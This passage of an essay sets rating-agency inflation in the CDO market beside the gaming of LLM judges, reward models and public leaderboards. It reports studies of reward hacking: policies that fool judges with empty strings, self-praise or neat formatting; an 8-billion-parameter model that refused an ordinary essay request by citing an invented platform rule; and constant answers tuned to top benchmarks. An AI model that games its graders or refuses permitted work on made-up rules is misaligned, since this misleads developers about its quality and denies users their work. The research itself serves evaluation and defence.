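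The agencies could loosen their criteria in response to each other without talking, because the arranger could tell one what the other had said. California's complaint also quotes Kai Gilkes, a managing director at Standard and Poor's, on how discussions about loosening criteria tended to go there. When an analyst was uncomfortable with an assumption, someone would say that Moody's was using an even lower one and ask, "are we really hung up on that assumption?" Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

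Standard and Poor's also moved towards Moody's when the Moody's model allowed less AAA than its own, which is harder to explain as catering because no arranger would have pressed for a smaller AAA share. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers usually designed deals around the Moody's model. The final AAA shares differed from that model's results by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the Standard and Poor's model. Alternatively, both agencies may have been responding to facts about a deal that only one of their models took into account.

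To distinguish these explanations, the researchers looked at what happened to the deals later. Adjustments by both Standard and Poor's and Moody's predicted downgrades. Whichever agency had originally been more pessimistic about a pool also downgraded the deal more severely.

This is good evidence that the agencies came to regret the adjustments. It is weaker evidence about how much investors lost, because a downgrade is also the agency's opinion. If an agency overrides its model and later goes back to it, it will downgrade the deals with the largest overrides the most, even if none of them defaults.

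Shopping and catering are also hard to separate completely. An agency caters because it knows that the issuer can shop.

### The agencies' reply

The agencies maintained that they had made an honest mistake about house prices, along with nearly everyone else. Tillman (2007), testifying to the Senate for Standard and Poor's, said the housing market had collapsed more severely and suddenly than the agency expected. When the Justice Department was about to sue, Standard and Poor's (2013) argued that it had seen the same subprime data as the rest of the market, including officials who said publicly in 2007 that the problems appeared contained. It pointed out that it had downgraded a record 400 mortgage bonds in 2006, and said every CDO the government had challenged had independently received the same rating from another agency.

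Falling house prices account for much of the error in the mortgage forecasts. Investors shared the agencies' optimism. Griffin and Tang cite earlier research on a widely traded index of corporate credit. Its prices between 2003 and 2005 implied that losses of 35 percent would happen about once in 763 years.

But a mistake about housing cannot explain why the agency used a looser pass mark for AAA than it had published, or why its adjustments for CDOs made of corporate loans averaged 16 points, twice the average for CDOs made mostly of mortgage bonds. And if the whole agency had made the same honest mistake, its departments should have used similar assumptions. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the department that rated new CDOs with the one that monitored them afterwards. The rating department, which brought in the business,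 used more favorable assumptions. The gap remained after they considered changes in the pools, delays between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007. CDOs rated on the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

The matching ratings from other agencies are also less reassuring if each agency adjusted its result towards its competitor's, because the second AAA was then partly a copy of the first.

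The agencies' other defence was that committees set the ratings and treated the model's output as only one consideration. This is a fair description of how CDO ratings worked, so a gap between model and rating is not in itself a sign of misconduct. But it also makes the committees responsible for the gap. If their judgment had added useful information, large adjustments should have been followed by fewer downgrades. For mortgage pools, Raiter says that the committee at Standard and Poor's checked that the analysts had followed the right steps and did not vote on the model's results.

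The 2015 settlement doesn't show how much of the inflation was deliberate. In it, Standard and Poor's acknowledged facts about its decisions on CDO Evaluator and its slow response to bad mortgages in 2007. Those facts don't include the allegations about LEVELS or any link between these decisions and the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured.

### The dispute over private credit

Similar complaints have arisen over private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) summarizes the dispute. In late 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chair of the Swiss bank UBS, warned that insurance companies were engaging in "ratings arbitrage". Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to the big agencies asking whether they had inflated recent ratings. In May 2026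 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that private credit had not yet been through a long downturn.

Insurers have a reason to want high ratings, since they need less capital to hold better-rated assets. Segram cites research from Columbia Business School suggesting that privately rated bonds become impaired twice as often as public bonds with the same grade.

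If that figure is right, a grade means something different in the private market, but the reason isn't clear from the figure alone. An agency may have relaxed its criteria for private deals, issuers may have shopped for the most lenient agency, or insurers may have bought the riskiest bonds within each grade, as CDO arrangers did. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the model's result for each bond as well as its rating, and the ratings that issuers requested but did not use. Griffin and colleagues recommended in 2013 that agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and every discretionary adjustment.

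### A developer that picks its own judge

A company that trains a language model often chooses the LLM judge that scores it. It can write the judge's instructions, edit the rubric and decide when to replace the judge with a better one. It may therefore be able to loosen the criteria just by changing a prompt, whereas an arranger had to persuade someone at a rating agency.

A company can raise its model's score by choosing among judges, even if none of them is biased. Suppose a company's new model is as good as its old one, so a perfect judge would pick the new model's answers half the time. The company tries five judges, each with a random error of about 3 percentage points. The most favorable result will on average be 3.5 points too high, so the company can report a 53.5 percent win rate for its new model. This is rating shopping, and the remedy is to choose the judge before seeing any results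 or to report all five results.

Editing the judge after seeing the scores is closer to catering. Suppose a rubric deducts points for unsupported claims, the new model loses many points this way, and someone argues that the rule is too strict and removes it. The rule may have been too strict, just as the binomial method may have been too crude. But if people question only the rules that hurt their own model, the rubric will get easier over time, even if each change sounds reasonable. The damage is greater when the company also uses the judge for training, because training then no longer penalizes the model for unsupported claims.

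A company may also put off adopting a stricter judge because the lower scores would make progress look like decline. Suppose the current judge gives the old model 78 and the new one 80, while a better judge, which catches more mistakes, gives the new model only 70. If the company publishes that 70 next to the old model's 78, the new model looks worse. If the better judge also scores the old model and gives it 66, the new model is clearly still ahead. Rescoring both models takes little work, whereas applying stricter criteria to old bonds would have forced Standard and Poor's to downgrade bonds that its clients had already sold.

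Developers can also use Griffin and Tang's test when people are allowed to overrule the judge. They would record the judge's verdict, the final decision and the reason for any difference. Suppose staff pass 100 answers that the judge failed. Outside experts then review those answers, mixed with 100 that the judge passed, without knowing which are which. If the experts find 90 good answers among those the judge passed and only 60 among those the staff passed, the staff are lowering the standard, whatever reasons they recorded.

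## Language models trained against reward models and LLM judges

A language model in training can raise its score by changing its answers, even if the developer never makes the judge more lenient. Researchers have measured how far this can separate the score from the quality of the answers, first with reward models and more recently with LLM judges.

### A rising score and falling quality

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices, and then optimized a policy against each small model.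 The gold model took no part in the optimization, so they could use its scores to check the policies.

With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which is the over-optimization mentioned earlier.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favors answers that the old one would rarely have given. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score R was close to

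R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β describes how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, and the gain peaks at d = α/2β.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers then gives a gain of 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 gives the maximum gain of 1.00. The best of 10,000 gives only 0.81, and the best of 24 million gives no gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

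Random error cannot explain the fall, because in the earlier bell-curve example, picking from more answers never made the winner worse. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, such as answers that have grown too long because longer ones used to tend to be better.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to when the gold score peaked. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

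The experiment did not account for errors in the gold model itself, so an answer that both models overrated would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

### What later work changed

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's exact shape is uncertain.

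Not every imperfect grader produces the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the answer it scores highest does no harm. The harm depends on whether the grader's errors favor something that optimization can produce more of. The paper also cites work in which quality could improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

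Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is well below log M, more optimization can still help. Once K is well above it, the reward model has little more to teach and the policy is mostly exploiting its errors. Data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent. The formula fitted well in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, though for the smallest reward model log M without the square root did about as well. Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so they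 have not yet shown that it holds when the policy itself is trained.

A developer can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons partway through training. If α and β stay the same each time, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, and the tenth adds 0.11βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains.

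### Judges that reason before they score

An LLM judge is often more accurate on a fixed set of answers when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this also makes it a better judge for training other models, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold model had learned from Reddit votes, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its choices. At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained on the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold score. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy was also better to train on than a later version of the same judge with 82.3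 percent accuracy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained policies for general assistance. When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, every policy followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had described. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor a rubric written by the gold judge prevented it. With reasoning judges, however, the gold judge's scores kept rising.

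The way the judges learned to reason may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that step and trained the judges only to reach the right score, policies exploited the reasoning judges too. Raychev and colleagues had no gold reasoning to imitate, because their gold model gave only verdicts. That gold model may also have shared some preferences with the judges that answered immediately. When they had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained against those judges in 42, too close to an even split to be conclusive. In both studies, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what happened when a policy was trained against that judge.

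Liu and colleagues then read what their best-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had written. When asked for a short essay on good habits, the model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then inserted a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for. It did this consistently in the about 100 answers they inspected.

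The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. The trick worked on judges the policy had never trained on, so a panel of judges might also have missed the problem. The rising gold scores were not evidence that the answers had improved. Similarly, Standard and Poor's had accepted ABN Amro's figure for past volatility without calculating it.

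### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Some judges also accept answers that have no content. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a single punctuation mark, or an opening such as "Thought process:", could pass as correct with many judges. Other researchers have since collected more of these patterns, including gibberish and fake system messages.

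Testing a judge on these patterns gives its false-positive rate for each one, the share of wrong answers of that kind that it accepts as right. But a flaw does no harm in training if the policy never produces the answers that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the false-positive rate with how often the policy produces the pattern before training begins. They call the result *exposure*:

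exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate

This is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can be expected to earn in each step at the start of training.

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.13 percent of its responses made a claim like "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct" without giving an answer. The judge accepted that sentence on 61 percent of problems, even though its prompt included the correct answer for comparison. Another 0.59 percent of responses resembled "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", which the judge accepted on 90 percent of problems.

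| Claim | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| "advanced algorithms" | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 | 3.3 |
| "following theorems" | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 | 1.4 |

The second claim was more likely to fool the judge, but the first earned more than twice as many rewards because the policy made it more often. The researchers predicted before training that the policy would exploit the first claim, probably between steps 44 and 153, and it did so at step 60.

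The policy in all these experiments was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answering math problems with whole-number answers. The researchers measured seven judges' false-positive rates for 14 patterns on 471 problems. The patterns appeared in only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step.

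They therefore planted the patterns before the main training by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every share. They then trained for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, three of which had no planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a hidden program checked the answers against the correct ones.

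The researchers tested the policy every ten steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that were wrong, used the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the pattern that the policy exploited first, and it includes ten further runs.

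| Measure | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with only two planted patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The runs with two planted patterns are a useful check because the patterns replaced only 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of the other two measures pointed to the second.

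Exposure also predicted the timing of exploitation. Patterns with twice the exposure were exploited in about half the time, which makes sense if a pattern takes over after being rewarded a roughly fixed number of times. The false-positive rate alone still helped predict which patterns would be exploited. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked the exploited one higher 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure. A developer who can test only the judge will learn which patterns are dangerous, but is much less likely to know which one will be exploited first.

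When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had come to dominate a main run, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. In some other runs, a second pattern replaced the first without such a rule. Once most answers used the first pattern, another could earn better scores if the judge accepted it even more often and the policy still sometimes produced it. Exposure measured at the start did not predict these later changes.

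### Why hard problems led to exploitation

In the main runs, policies exploited the judge only when trained on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They did so in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems and planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, explains much of the difference. It has the policy write a group of answers to each problem, eight in this study, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

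√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

and the algorithm makes answers with a larger advantage more common. Suppose the policy writes "{" and the judge accepts it. If the other seven answers fail, the "{" gets an advantage of 2.47. If five of them also pass, it gets only 0.54. In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

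To spread during training, a trick also has to pass the judge more often than the policy's ordinary answers do. A pattern that passes 60 percent of the time will spread if ordinary answers pass 20 percent of the time, but on easy problems, where ordinary answers pass about 65 percent of the time, training will tend to remove it. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which might explain some of the gap.

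### The more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

The seven judges included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after further training to check answers. That training made it more accurate on ordinary answers but worse at rejecting empty ones.

| | General model | Trained to check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
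| Accepts "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Exploited, in three runs on hard problems | once | three times |

The accuracy test used 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half right and half wrong. Real answers almost never consist of a single bracket, so the test could hardly detect the flaw. Both judges were used to train the same three starting policies, which rules out differences in how often those policies produced the patterns. Another research group had already noticed the same reversal between these two judges, and exposure accounts for it.

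The mortgage models had likewise fitted old loans well and failed on the ones made after lending changed.

### A rubric judge with a known bias

When a judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or some quirk of the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own:

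training score = rubric score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. If the feature is self-praise, an answer with a rubric score of 0.5 that includes it would get 1.0, more than a better answer that scores 0.9 without it. The researchers train the policy on the total and can track the rubric score separately.

The experiments tested four features (certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

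| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares good and bad answers early in training. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a bad one. Within each task, exploitation started later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while one more common in bad answers is held back by their lower rubric scores. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

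They think the policy failed to exploit the other two combinations because it rarely produced the feature on that task. This fits the idea of exposure, since even a large bonus has little effect if the policy never earns it.

Self-praise took the longest to spread but did the most damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training on the rubric without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1, even though the training score went up.

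The researchers also built an AI agent to find when exploitation began from the training records, without seeing the separate rubric scores. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, missed three of the six cases, probably because a stock phrase is easier to notice when comparing early answers with late ones. A developer could also try to prevent exploitation, for example with rubric dropout, which leaves out random parts of the rubric during training.

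### Favored words and neat formatting

Biases like those Wang and colleagues planted also occur without being planted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checked contract clauses for legal problems. An LLM judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers, and a second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to raise the score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

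The optimizer could change only the instructions, not the model's weights, so reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. Wahi reports another case in which an optimizer meant to improve a judge of computer code replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s were on average closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the software selected the broken judge as the best version.

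These are one engineer's reports from systems in commercial use. The contract-compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little, but a jump from 23 to 80 percent is too large to come from one or two cases.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes reward hacking that happened by accident. Su was training four models on different mixtures of rewards, and in one of 16 runs, accuracy on a test called SimpleQA jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent. The model in that run was Qwen3-4B. Its only reward came from GPT-4o, which checked its answers to a different set of questions against the correct answers. GPT-4o also graded SimpleQA.

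Su then checked the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of them, much less than the peak on the training curve, but only 6.7 percent contained the correct answer, down from 8.0 percent before training. The model had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". GPT-4o graded consistently, accepting between 32 and 34 percent of the same answers each time Su repeated the grading.

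To test whether formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the original model's answers without changing their content. The share that GPT-4o accepted as correct rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent, and to 20.0 percent when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This suggests a bias towards neat formatting, but its size is uncertain. The reformatting model may also have corrected some wrong answers, and a stronger model would do so more often.

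Su replaced a long grading prompt full of examples and special cases with a five-line prompt to check whether the two answers meant the same thing. Many later runs showed no reward hacking. The simpler prompt may well have helped, but 15 of the original 16 runs had shown no reward hacking either.

### How far better judges help

Some judges already resist the emptiest tricks. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of the 471 math problems, "True" on 0.4 percent, and none of the other strings that Lyu and colleagues tried. They calculated that those two strings would each earn less than 0.17 undeserved rewards per step, so they did not train a policy against this judge. Even xVerify-0.5B-I, a tiny model built to check answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also from 2026, accepted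 "{" on 84.7 percent of problems. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge they use, which takes little work for a list of known strings.

This is encouraging for tasks with a short correct answer, where the judge only has to compare two answers, but much less so for open-ended work. The judges that accepted made-up platform rules, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, were far more capable than the policy that fooled them. Wahi's judge, from a leading model family of 2026, gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as "defensive". The judge had seen the relevant code and misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

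Wahi rewrote that judge's rubric several times, but the judge's agreement with the reference scores did not improve. Having it explain its reasons before scoring, instead of after, raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Most of the reference scores came from a tuned model rather than human experts.

Subtle biases are also harder to test for in advance. A developer can calculate exposure only for a pattern that somebody has thought of, and nobody had listed a refusal that cites an invented rule. In Liu's experiments, gold scores began to climb quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, while the runs by Lyu and colleagues stopped at 300. An audit before training can remove known flaws, but the developer still has to read samples of the answers during training, especially after a sudden jump in the score. Su and Liu both discovered what their policies were doing by reading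 samples. A hidden judge could provide another warning, unless the same answers fool it too.

All the controlled experiments were small. Lyu and colleagues used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and planted the patterns themselves, and their 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of that policy. Wang and colleagues used one policy with 4 billion parameters and an artificial bonus. Liu and colleagues' policy that invented platform rules had 8 billion parameters, and two others they trained did much worse with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

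It is unclear whether larger models would show more or less exploitation. A stronger policy can solve more problems honestly, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on problems the policy could usually solve. But developers have little reason to keep training a model on problems it already solves reliably. On harder problems, a stronger policy could write more convincing false claims than an 8-billion-parameter model, whose claims already fooled GPT-4.1.

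## Benchmarks, leaderboards and AI reviewers gamed from outside

A company that enters a model in a public ranking, or a researcher who submits a paper to a conference, may get only one score that counts, from someone else's grader. But outsiders can practise in private, or submit several versions and publish only the best result.

### A constant answer that beat real models

By 2024 developers were promoting new models with scores from automatic benchmarks, in which an LLM judge grades answers to a fixed set of questions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program could top these rankings without answering any of the questions. The program, a "null model", returned the same text to every question.

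The researchers assumed that a cheater could send text to the judge and see its verdicts, as any paying customer could, but could not see its weights or the benchmark's questions. They first tried to persuade the judge with texts that contained self-praise or claimed to meet every criterion. These texts had a win rate below 1 percent with the judge, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

Next they wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which caused the judge to misidentify the answers it was comparing. They then added characters at the start, made random changes to them, and kept the changes that scored better on a few public questions. The tuned text also worked on the benchmarks' own questions, which they had not used for tuning.

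| Benchmark | Questions | Constant answer | After trial and error | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

One of AlpacaEval's safeguards made the cheating more effective. LLM judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark adjusts its win rates for length. The constant answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 percent.

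A person would have rejected the constant answer at once, and a simple program could have detected that all 805 answers were identical. Zheng and colleagues warned that a determined cheater could use a language model to write less obvious versions.

Their scores come from a judge that is now three years old, but benchmarks of this kind are still in use. The policy that Liu and colleagues found to be inventing rules in 2026 got its high score on Arena-Hard, with a newer judge.

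### Publishing the best of 27 models

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, and converts the results to a scale like chess ratings. On that scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

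Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had developed them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate, because a model's answer can be wrong. Arena published a score only if the developer released the model, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that scored best.

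Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the copies was ordinary luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if the margin is a 95 percent interval. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the average gain from picking the best score is the standard error times a factor that depends on the number of tries. The factors in the table come from the University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics*.

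| Identical variants tested | Factor | Gain if the standard error is 11 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |

The last column is based on the operators' own estimate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The factor for 50 is 2.25, which implies a standard error of about 5. The two standard errors are compatible because a score becomes more precise as votes accumulate.

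Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, which they report as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Luck can't produce spreads that wide once a model has thousands of votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

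The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. If 27 variants truly differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds a standard error of 11, the top variant will score about 37 points above the average. About 24 of those points are real and 13 are luck. Fresh votes after the release will remove the luck, so the variant's score will fall to about 24 points above the average.

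However, new votes can't correct for the voters' own tastes, so a model tuned to please voters may keep its high score no matter how many are cast. After the release of Llama 4, Arena said that Meta's entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from Arena. They trained three versions of one model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples coming from the site. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 percent, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Arena's operators pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can train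 for that benchmark without making a model better in general, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for the public vote.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

A reader of the leaderboard doesn't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants would make a given lead unconvincing.

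The correction needed for testing many variants depends on whether their errors are correlated. Related models that answer the same fixed questions tend to get the same ones right, so testing many of them gives fewer chances of a fluke than testing as many independent models. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant faces different users and different questions. In the 135,632 votes that Yang and Chen analyzed, the errors of related models were close to independent, so nearly every hidden variant counts as an independent one.

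The top model in those votes led by 2.47 standard errors. That lead would be convincing for a model tested once (the usual threshold is 1.64) but not for the best of 27. Another gap near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, was still convincing after correcting for choosing the best of 27.

Most gaps between neighboring models are too small for private testing to matter. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbors from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. The difference was large enough to rule out chance in only three pairs, even assuming no private testing.

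### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that Cohere had tested nine such models in 2025. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

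Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules as of April 30, the score of any model first tested under a code name is now preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. A developer that wants a score published before the release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But developers may still test several variants and get the results privately. Willison objected in 2025 that the operators' first reply didn't address this problem, and the new rules don't let readers see how many variants lost.

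Submitting several models to Arena and publishing only the best score resembles rating shopping, in which an arranger takes one deal to several agencies and publishes only the best rating. A lucky Arena score doesn't last, because it keeps changing as people vote, whereas a lucky bond rating stands until the agency reviews it.

Arena has also come to depend on some of the companies it ranks. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this service reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after its launch. Rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when issuers pay them. The public's votes still determine Arena's scores, so a customer can't just ask for a higher one. But Arena writes the rules on private testing, and developers who benefit from lenient rules are among its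 potential customers.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

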